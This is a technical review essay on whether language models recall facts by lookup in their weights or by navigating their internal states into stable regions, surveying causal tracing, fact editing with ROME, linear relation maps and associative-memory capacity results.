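# Facts as stable regions in language models: retrieval or navigation?

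## What does it mean to call a fact a stable region?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model continues with "Paris". It does so because training adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until continuations like this one became likely, not because a programmer entered the fact. Researchers disagree about how the trained network gets from the prompt to the answer.

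One account is that the model looks the fact up. "France" and "capital" together form a cue that matches an association in the weights, and the model reads out what the association contains. This is retrieval, the more common view. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) argue for a different kind of memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They explain that retrieval is appealing because no pattern links countries to the names of their capitals, so a network seems to have no option but to memorise the pairs by brute force.

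The other account is navigation. The model's internal state, a long list of numbers, changes step by step until it reaches a region of the space of possible states from which the model produces "Paris". Many differently worded questions lead to that same region. *The Shape of Wisdom*, by the independent researcher Rana (2026), claims that the state of a question moves into a region shared by all questions that get the same answer from the model. The claim rests on 2,256 questions and four open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion weights.

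The blog essay *LLMs Do Not Remember Facts, They Encode Patterns* (tsp, 2026) argues that a model asked for the capital of Austria does not retrieve "Vienna". In this view, the prompt pushes the model's state into a region where "Vienna" becomes very probable, which the essay compares to "an attractor in a probability field". The essay is an opinion piece without experiments. Its claim is stronger than Rana's because it rules out a lookup. In Rana's account, a lookup could still bring states with the same answer together, and Rana writes of the model retrieving a fact.

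### The parts of a language model

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set by training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The *state* at a token position is the vector the model holds there after a given layer; many papers call it the residual stream activation. Among the models studied in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, has 24 layers and states of 896 numbers, and OLMo-7B has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers.

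Each layer changes the state by addition, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of methods for studying these networks. Attention heads add first. An attention head copies selected information from earlier token positions to the current one, which is how anything about "France" can reach the last word of the prompt, "is", where the answer has to appear. Then the feed-forward layer adds its part, working on every position separately. Leaving aside a gate that many recent models include, it computes

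σ(x · K) · V

where x is the incoming state, K a set of "key" vectors, V an equal number of "value" vectors, and σ a function that suppresses weak matches. The layer compares the state with every key and adds up the values whose keys match. Researchers often describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories for this reason, and the description is close to the lookup account. The formula does not settle the question, though. Any value that the layer adds is also a displacement of the state, so one and the same operation counts as reading out a memory and as taking a step through the space.

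After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary (151,936 tokens in Qwen2-0.5B) by how well the final state lines up with that token's output vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" gets the highest score for a range of final states. Any model that can give the answer therefore has a "Paris region" in a trivial sense, and the region account is only interesting if there is more to it than that.

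### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers find out what a state contains by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from the model's states. Rana uses a related, especially simple method based on answer centroids. For example, the answer centroid of Argentina is the average state, at one layer, over all the training questions that the model answered with "Argentina". Rana then assigns each new question the answer whose centroid is nearest to its state, and counts how often this matches the model's actual answer.

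Such a method can succeed for trivial reasons, so it needs controls. When Rana shuffled the answers among the questions, the nearest centroid matched in 6% to 8% of cases. Using only the spelling of the question, without any model, gave 11% to 18%, since a name that sounds Japanese already suggests Japan. Only accuracy above these figures reflects information from the model.

Even a very accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers may *ablate* a component, setting its output to zero or to an average, and see whether the answer gets worse. They may also *patch* a state, replacing it with a state from another run. Causal tracing, a technique from 2022, uses patching. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt about the Space Needle, which is in Seattle. The experimenter runs the prompt normally and saves all the states,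 runs it again with random noise on the words "Space Needle" so that "Seattle" becomes unlikely, and then restores one saved state at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information needed for the answer.

A state can also simply move. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Lyon". Rana would replace its state h with

h′ = h + c(Paris) − c(Lyon)

where c is the answer centroid at that layer, and let the remaining layers run. A change of answer means little until a random move of the same length has failed to produce "Paris", because any large enough push will disrupt something.

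### Four things that "stable" can mean

Writers who call a fact a stable region can mean quite different properties, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

In the weakest sense, a fact is a stable region if the answer survives rewording. For example, the model outputs "Paris" after "The capital of France is", "Which city is France's capital?" and the same question in German. Anyone can check this from the outputs alone, but it implies very little about the model's internal states, because many states yield "Paris" and the three final states may lie far apart. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far the state moves when the phrasing, format, context or language changes, using 4,411 factual and mathematical items and 16 open models. For each item, they took the drift of the state, removed the part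 that all items shared, and divided the rest by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. A drift of 1 means that the state for France's capital moves as far as the typical distance between the states for two countries' capitals.

Shi and colleagues define stability as 1/(1 + drift), so a drift of 1 gives a score of 0.5. OLMo-2-32B was the most accurate of the 16 models on factual items, at 90.3%, but its average stability score was only 0.44. Evidently a model can answer reworded questions well even when its states shift. Some of that drift may be harmless, and Shi and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily reflect a change in what the model knows. Within a single model, items with steadier states also tended to stay correct when reworded, so stability and consistent accuracy are related but not the same.

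A second property is convergence, which means that different questions lead to nearby states. "Where is the Louvre?" doesn't ask about capitals, but its state ends up near that of "The capital of France is". Rana's centroids capture this property. Convergence across one set of wordings doesn't guarantee that other wordings will converge too. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), who describe learned facts as attractor basins in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, found that when training used a single template, recall fell to about 0% in any other format. The states can also converge so close to the border with "Lyon" that a slight push changes the answer.

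The size of the region also matters. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) report that "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" reach nearly identical positions at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, even though the questions have different answers. That region corresponds to a topic, so something else must pick out the fact.

A third property is flat output, which means that slightly disturbing the state hardly changes the model's output. Janiak and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They took the states A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and raised α from 0 to 1. With unrelated prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again, as if the path had crossed a single border. They saw the same pattern in several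 other model families but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found such plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, by rotating a state at layer 2 and measuring the effect just before the end of the model.

Flatness is a property of the area around a single state. Two wordings of the France question could lie on separate plateaus, with other answers in between, and a third wording could lie on a plateau that yields "Lyon". Flatness also doesn't require a disturbance to disappear, since it can reach the last layer in a direction that doesn't affect the choice of word.

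If it does disappear, the model has the fourth property, return: later layers pull the disturbed state back. Testing for this requires comparing the disturbed and undisturbed states through the layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measures the angle between the two states, the ratio of their lengths, and how much of the push remains along its original direction. The third measure is the most informative because the angle can shrink without a return. If later layers add the same long vector to both states, the states point in increasingly similar directions, but the gap between them doesn't change. (Questions that share an answer can also converge in this way, without any pull.) In those experiments, both the angle and the remaining push shrank, as expected in a real return. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) studies return locally, distinguishing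 places where a small area of states contracts from places where it expands.

A return can still come too late if the push happens two layers before the end, because the model may undo only half of it and answer "Lyon." Each question may also return only to its own path, so that the France question and the Louvre question never reach the same state, while a reworded France question follows another path to a wrong answer. Strictly, an *attractor* is a set toward which repeated updates carry nearby states, and its *basin* is the set of starting states that end there. A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, has attractors in this sense and restores a damaged pattern by updating it repeatedly. For "Paris" to be an attractor that many questions share, convergence and return would both have to hold, with the same destination. Papers often use "attractor" and "basin" for behavior that meets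 only some of these conditions.

### What the two accounts predict

The table separates predictions that could tell lookup from regions from those that could not.

| Test | Lookup account | Region account | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Same answer if the new wording produces the same cue | Same answer if the new wording leads to the same region | Yes |
| Edit one fact in the weights | Related facts stay as they were | Related facts shift too, if the arrangement of entity vectors holds the facts | No |
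| Disturb the state slightly: the answer | Unchanged while the same cue still matches best | Unchanged while the state stays in the region | Yes |
| Disturb the state slightly: its later course | No return to a shared place expected | Return toward the place that "Paris" questions share | No |
| Errors: confidence | A wrong match can give a confident answer | A wrong region can give a confident answer | Yes |
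| Errors: content | Confusion between similar cues | Neighbouring answers, or links between things that never occurred together in training | Partly |

The evidence people cite most readily for regions is that a fact survives rewording, but this does not distinguish a region from a lookup. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one entity across aliases, typos and languages. A lookup that used such a neuron as its cue would pass every rewording test.

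Edits are more informative, with two reservations. First, Noroozizadeh and colleagues predict side effects because they expect facts to be hard to edit one at a time where the positions of the entity vectors encode them all at once. That claim is about how the weights store facts, and someone could accept Rana's regions and reject it. Second, an edit can fail even under pure lookup. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), a model can reach the same fact by several separate routes, so changing one may leave the old answer in place. Damage to neighbouring facts is therefore stronger evidence against pure lookup than a failed edit.

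A pull that corrects disturbed states could also have a cause unrelated to how the model finds facts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim start from the theory that a network must clean up the interference created by packing more features into its states than the states have dimensions. Such a network would correct small disturbances whether or not it looked its facts up. A pull toward the *common* position of questions with the same answer would be evidence for regions.

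Errors are the least useful evidence for distinguishing retrieval from navigation. When a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, Sydney may lie close to Canberra in the model's representation space, or training texts may have paired "Australia" with "Sydney" more often. A false link between two things that never appeared together in training is harder to explain with a lookup table, which in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' comparison contains only the associations seen in training.

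## How does a model get from "The capital of France is" to "Paris"?

The usual description of the computation has four steps. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about France to the state at "France". Information about the relation, "capital of", reaches the last position, "is". Attention heads at that position then extract the attribute from the state at "France", and later layers raise the score of "Paris" above that of every other token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls most of this the "canonical picture". The experiments behind this picture mostly used models from before 2024 with fewer than 7 billion weights. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have confirmed the outline and revised several parts.

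### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

The formula of a feed-forward layer, σ(x · K) · V, resembles a memory whatever numbers K and V contain. To see what training puts in them, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each feed-forward layer. The researchers picked 10 random keys from each layer, found the 25 training passages that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns among them. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, for example to passages ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to subject matter. One key in layer 16, for instance, matched passages about television shows.

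Geva and colleagues compared the token whose score each value raised most with the word that followed the passage best matching that value's key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 they agreed for up to 3.5% of pairs, against 0.0004% for random tokens, so some pairs in the upper layers do link a context to its continuation, as a stored fact would. Most pairs failed the test, but it may be too strict for the lower layers, whose values may represent tokens differently from the output vectors.

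Each layer also combines many pairs at once. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the token that the whole layer favoured was not the top token of any single value. A layer could therefore favour "Paris" even if "Paris" is not the top token of any of its values. This is much looser than a dictionary with one entry per fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as only one interpretation of the formula.

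### How the state at "France" fills up

The 2020 experiments concerned text in general. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for facts by applying causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

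States near the end of the network at the last position also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The discovery was the early site. In the France prompt, it would mean that a state in the first third of the network, at a word that doesn't have to produce the answer, already carries much of what the model needs to produce "Paris".

Meng and colleagues then tested the feed-forward and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring what the feed-forward layers had added recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring what attention had added recovered 1.6. They also restored individual states while keeping the feed-forward layers at that position in their damaged condition. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Keeping attention in its damaged condition produced no such difference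 between lower and higher layers. The middle feed-forward layers must therefore do something with the name that makes the fact available.

A year later, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) made it clearer what they do. The researchers studied about 1,200 correctly answered prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, with 6 billion. They took the state at the last subject token and scored the whole vocabulary against it, as the model does with its final state. For "Iron Man", the top tokens late in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure how closely the top tokens related to the subject across many subjects, the researchers counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words.

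The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the input vectors of the subject's tokens, it averaged only 4.1% for GPT-2. When the researchers set ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at that position, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Scoring a mid-network state as if it were a final one is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the approximation can't easily explain a fall of 88%.

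The state at "France" would then contain far more than "Paris". When the subject comes before the relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by", the state at the subject has to contain far more than the answer, because it cannot draw on later tokens, including those that express the relation. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before "France" and can influence the state there, so enrichment could in principle already favour "Paris".

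### From "France" to the last position

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so blocking it at different layers shows where information reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen words, across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. Information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

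The researchers next examined what attention added to the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the addition at one or more layers ranked the model's eventual answer above every other token. The feed-forward layers' additions did this in 31.3% of prompts. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention dropped to 30.2%.

The attention heads promote one attribute over hundreds of others. They don't merely carry over the top-ranked token in the subject's state, where the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens. The heads depend on enrichment, since replacing the subject's state with one from an early layer cut the rate of extraction by up to half.

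Some attention heads seem to store part of the fact themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link the subject's tokens to the attribute. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, some of which contained hundreds. These results are only estimates, because the method applies the weights to the plain input vectors rather than to the enriched states that the head receives. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that feed-forward layers store the facts and attention only moves them.

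Rana suggests that the arrival of the attribute may also explain why the answer becomes readable at the last position within a single layer, but did not test this.

### Relations as linear maps

Extraction can be surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one formula could replace everything the model does between the enriched subject and the answer:

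attribute = W × subject + b

Here "subject" is the model's state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and "attribute" is the final state from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation, so the same W and b for "capital of" would have to turn the state for France into one that yields "Paris" and the state for Japan into one that yields "Tokyo".

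Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model's derivatives instead of training it to give the right answers. These derivatives measure how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the subject's state changes slightly. The researchers averaged them over eight examples of a relation and multiplied the result by a constant, because the derivatives understate how far the final state moves. Then they applied the map to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same first token as the full model.

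The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J, and used only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. It did badly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, where GPT-J gave correct answers that no such map reproduced.

Two simpler formulas lost much of the accuracy. One dropped W and kept the vector b, so that every subject moved by the same displacement. It would have done as well as the full formula if "capital of" were a fixed displacement, the same from France to Paris as from Japan to Tokyo. The other applied the map to the subject's input vector, before the early layers had added information to it.

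A model that applies one shared matrix W to every country could still be using lookup, even though W has no separate entry for France. The feed-forward layers may have already written "Paris" in coded form into the state at "France", in which case W only has to decode it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of this kind, in which the subject's vector contains the answers to all its relations and the relation selects one.

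### A sum of weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several mechanisms working side by side, rather than the single chain suggested so far, in which the relation picks one attribute out of the subject's state. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023. Every component adds its output to the state, and the final scores depend almost linearly on that state, so they could calculate how much each attention head adds to each token's score. They also split each head's contribution by the words it came from.

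Some attention heads draw at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. These *subject heads* raise the scores of the subject's attributes, whatever the relation. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised "basketball". For *relation heads*, the ratio is reversed. After "Germany has capital city", they raise "Berlin", "London" and "Rome", largely regardless of the country. *Mixed heads* raise both the subject's attributes and answers that fit the relation. Much like relation heads, the feed-forward layers at the last position raise a whole class of answers without favoring the correct one.

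None of these is enough alone, but their sum can be. In an example with invented numbers, the subject heads add 2 points to both "Paris" and "French", and the relation heads add 2 points to each of "Paris", "Rome" and "London". "Paris" then has 4 points and the other words have 2 each. Since the model turns scores into probabilities exponentially, "Paris" is e² (about seven) times as likely as each of the others. Such sums also explain why wrong answers that are other attributes of the subject or other capitals rank high in the model's output.

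The last of the four steps needs a correction for Pythia, because the later feed-forward layers raise the scores of "Rome" and "London" as well as "Paris", and the preference for "Paris" comes mostly from attention. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, though the correct answer usually ranked first. Their early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

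*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) extends the additive account to facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, using prompts in which a year determines the right answer. In four open models, the year affects the answer by two routes. In the first, it shapes the state at the last token of the subject before attention reads that state. In the second, the year reaches the last position directly from the prompt, and the feed-forward layers there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The two routes' contributions add up, and most prompts use both. For such facts, the late feed-forward layers evidently do more than make a class of answers more likely.

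*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an additive mechanism that needs only a single layer and no feed-forward part. One head responds to the relation, another filters out attributes that don't belong to the subject, and together they give the right answer. The construction proves what such a network can do, but trained models with dozens of layers may do something else.

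Additive recall is consistent with a looser version of the lookup account, in which no single cue has to match the whole question. Each contribution could be the result of a separate lookup, with "Germany" or "capital" as its cue.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions require a fact that the prompt does not mention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

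To find out, the researchers built a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers out of 30 million *features*, artificial units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then calculated which active features strengthened which others, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features. The "Texas" features, together with those for "capital", strengthen features that make the model output "Austin". The "Dallas" features also strengthen these "Austin" features directly, bypassing "Texas".

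A diagram of the replacement model doesn't prove anything about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected Claude's tendency to name a capital, and it named the capitals of other states. In the most telling experiment, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

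The swap is strong evidence for an intermediate step. The later part of the computation used "California" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", which memorisation of the sentence cannot explain. Each step could still be a lookup, first of Texas and then of its capital, so the swap does not show whether the model is retrieving or navigating.

Anthropic's method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, but do not claim that it is general.

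A similar experiment on an open model supports this. *ADAG* (2026) describes an automatic method for labelling groups of features and tests it on Llama 3.1 8B with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Altering most of the reported groups, one at a time, left the probability of "Austin" at 94% or more. Altering the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%, as if the model had stopped after the first step. Altering "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1%, possibly the start of "Oklahoma City", and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Llama evidently has separable components for the state and for the request for a capital, although altering one group at a time is a weaker test than a swap.

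### How the sequence has held up

The two sites that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL also appear in newer models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found them in every language model tested, one in the early layers at the subject and the other in the middle to late layers at the last position. In three models that extend such language models to images, only the late site was active. The early steps of recall apparently don't happen when the subject is a picture, even though the underlying language model performs them for text.

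The role of each component varies more between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-type models, as expected, but attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers in Qwen-type models. Conclusions about GPT-2 therefore do not automatically apply to Qwen models, which are among the most commonly studied in recent research, including Rana's.

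Enrichment seems to depend on a combination of components even in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored parts of one such model after damage to the subject. No single feed-forward layer had an effect above about 0.03, but restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 together scored 0.781. Restoring the attention of the first layer, layer 0, scored 0.238, and restoring it along with those feed-forward layers scored 0.943. The attention layer apparently prepares the subject's state, and the eight feed-forward layers then build up the fact.

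The largest revision concerns which layers a fact requires. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* searches Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject. It illustrates the search with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The first step is to find the earliest layer after which the state at "Merkel" can be frozen without losing the answer "German". In the illustration, this is layer 9.

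Then they skip layers by feeding the state straight from the input into a higher layer and filling the positions in between with states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The state can jump from the input to layer 4, but not to layer 5, and from layer 4 it can jump directly to layer 8.

For most facts, the search found several necessary layers, with many layers between them that the model could do without. It also found a second sequence of layers that sufficed, usually deeper and longer than the first. This suggests that enrichment is a sequence of particular transformations, often in non-adjacent layers, and that the model has a spare sequence for many facts. The result is evidence against any account in which one layer matches "Angela Merkel" and supplies "German".

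### Does a fact have an address?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that the middle feed-forward layers store facts, and that the model recalls a fact there while processing the last token of its subject. If so, changing the weights of one such layer should change what the model recalls. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME and used it, for example, to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris.

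ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v. (This W belongs to one layer and has nothing to do with the linear map of a relation.) The key k\* for the Space Needle is the average activation inside the layer at the end of its name, after various random openings. The method then searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" and that disturbs its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, it replaces W with

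Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C records how keys usually vary in Wikipedia text, and Λ is the missing part of the value, v\* − Wk\*, divided by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* then gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is exactly v\*. Other keys change little as long as they differ enough from k\*.

On a test with 10,000 facts, models edited with ROME gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Ordinary retraining of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so ROME's success rate alone does not show that the method had found the right place. Meng and colleagues put more weight on harder tests, in which ROME's changes carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects. Competing methods' changes either failed to carry over or affected other subjects too.

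Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raised the main objection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They reasoned that if tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer to which that fact traces. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, many of which traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally change. Yet editing at layer 6 achieved, on average, 99% of the possible improvement. Facts that traced more strongly to layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

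This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and with different tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its largest contribution came in an artificial task that uses the same noisy input as tracing.

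Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds states that carry information about the fact during one run of the model, while editing finds weights where a change is enough to alter the answer. An edit at layer 6 can add "Paris" to the state of the Space Needle so strongly that it overrides whatever layers 16 to 20 contribute about Seattle. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* offers a related explanation, in which an edit works if it changes a transformation that the fact has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

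Neither explanation makes the tracing results wrong. Averaged over many facts, the state at the subject's last token carries the decisive information from an early stage, and ROME works better at that token than elsewhere, as Hase and colleagues themselves point out. A fact therefore has an address in the limited sense that we can identify the word of the prompt, and roughly the depth in the network, at which information about it becomes available.

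The stronger sense, in which a particular layer or set of weights contains "France, capital, Paris" and nothing else can supply that fact, has little support. Feed-forward layers combine hundreds of pairs for each token, some attention heads contain links between subjects and attributes, and a second set of layers can often supply the same fact. These findings are still compatible with retrieval, because a memory can spread each association over many weights and still return it when given the right cue. Hase and colleagues worked with short prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models might store facts in more distinct places, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have spare routes to the same fact, show no sign of this.

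## In what form do the weights hold a fact?

Theorists usually model a lookup memory as a matrix that links arbitrary cues to arbitrary contents. Since 2025, a rival description, in which the arrangement of the entities' vectors encodes the facts, has gained support. The two descriptions differ in how many facts the weights can hold, what a model can infer from them, and what happens when someone changes a fact.

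### Cues, contents and interference

An associative memory gives every cue a vector k and every content a vector v, multiplies each pair and adds up the products:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Each product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix as large as W itself, so a fact can affect every weight and no weight belongs to a single fact. Recall is a multiplication of W by a cue k:

Wk = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · k)

The term kᵢ · k measures how much the stored cue kᵢ overlaps with k, the cue in use. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). The memory therefore returns a blend of all its stored contents, each weighted by how much its cue overlaps with k.

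Suppose the memory holds two facts, France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, with the orthogonal cues France = (1, 0) and Japan = (0, 1). The cue for France then returns exactly the vector for Paris. If Japan is instead (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 but overlaps with France by 0.6, the cue for France returns Paris + 0.6 × Tokyo. If the vectors for the two cities are orthogonal, "Paris" scores 1 and "Tokyo" 0.6, so the answer is still right but its lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

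With more facts, such interference can add up to a wrong answer. For example, a memory of national languages might hold the pairs France–French, Germany–German and Austria–German, with the cues for Germany and Austria each overlapping the cue for France by 0.6. The cue for France then returns French + 1.2 × German, so the model outputs "German".

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the wanted part of the result the signal and the rest cross-talk. An associative memory works best when its cues have as little in common as possible. In such a memory, the vector for France is only a label, and any similarity between it and the vector for Germany adds cross-talk.

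### How many facts fit

A space with d dimensions has at most d orthogonal vectors, so recall without cross-talk is limited to d facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a memory can hold about d² facts if it tolerates a little cross-talk.

A rough calculation explains the gain. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, as often negatively as positively. When the memory recalls "Paris", each unrelated fact changes the score of a given wrong answer by about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d, with one factor from the cues and one from the contents. The changes from N facts largely cancel out, leaving about √N/d, which is well below the signal of 1 as long as N is well below d². With 1,000 dimensions, the limit rises from 1,000 facts to about a million divided by a logarithmic factor. Since W has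 d² weights, the number of facts grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

The result depends on a lenient standard of success, since the right answer only has to score higher than the others, whereas a Hopfield network has to restore the whole pattern. The result also requires every cue to have its own content. If many cues share the same content, as Germany and Austria do above, the limit can fall back to about d.

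A feed-forward layer avoids this second restriction. In the construction that Nichani and colleagues use, it in effect raises every overlap to a higher power. At the third power, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 while a perfect match stays at 1, so cross-talk shrinks. The capacity is again nearly proportional to the number of weights.

A question about France's capital combines a subject, France, with a relation, "capital of". Nichani and colleagues therefore also studied a single-layer transformer on prompts that hide one subject and one relation among meaningless tokens. They proved that the transformer can answer every prompt correctly if it has roughly as many weights as facts in either its attention or its feed-forward part, provided that attention also has enough capacity to filter out the meaningless tokens.

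In the version that relies on the feed-forward layer, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the layer maps this sum to "Paris". In the version without a feed-forward layer, the attention weights map "France" to a blend of all its attributes and "capital" to a blend of all capitals. "Paris" appears in both blends, so it gets the highest score in their sum. Chughtai and colleagues observed similar sums in Pythia.

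The proofs assume that no two relations share an answer. This holds for capitals and presidents but not for capitals and birthplaces, because Paris is both a capital and a birthplace. Within that limit, experiments showed, as the theory predicted, that the number of facts small transformers could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to their total number of weights, and that attention weights could partly replace feed-forward weights. Nichani and colleagues also proved that no other scheme could do better by more than logarithmic factors.

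In their analysis of training, a simplified model learns the relation before the subject, and for a while it answers a question about France's capital with a random capital. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses the same task to study how the choice of training algorithm affects this sequence.

Garcia and colleagues have since improved the capacity result. When the vectors point evenly in all directions, their construction stores F facts using a number of weights proportional to F log F, which is the theoretical minimum. The vectors in real language models aren't spread evenly. Similar cues and similar contents both add to cross-talk, which increases the number of weights needed.

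They also found that a feed-forward layer can hold every fact and still be of little use inside a transformer, because other words in the prompt always add some noise to the cue that attention delivers. The transformer's accuracy lagged until the right answers scored clearly higher than the wrong ones. So to work in practice, a lookup memory has to tolerate slightly noisy cues.

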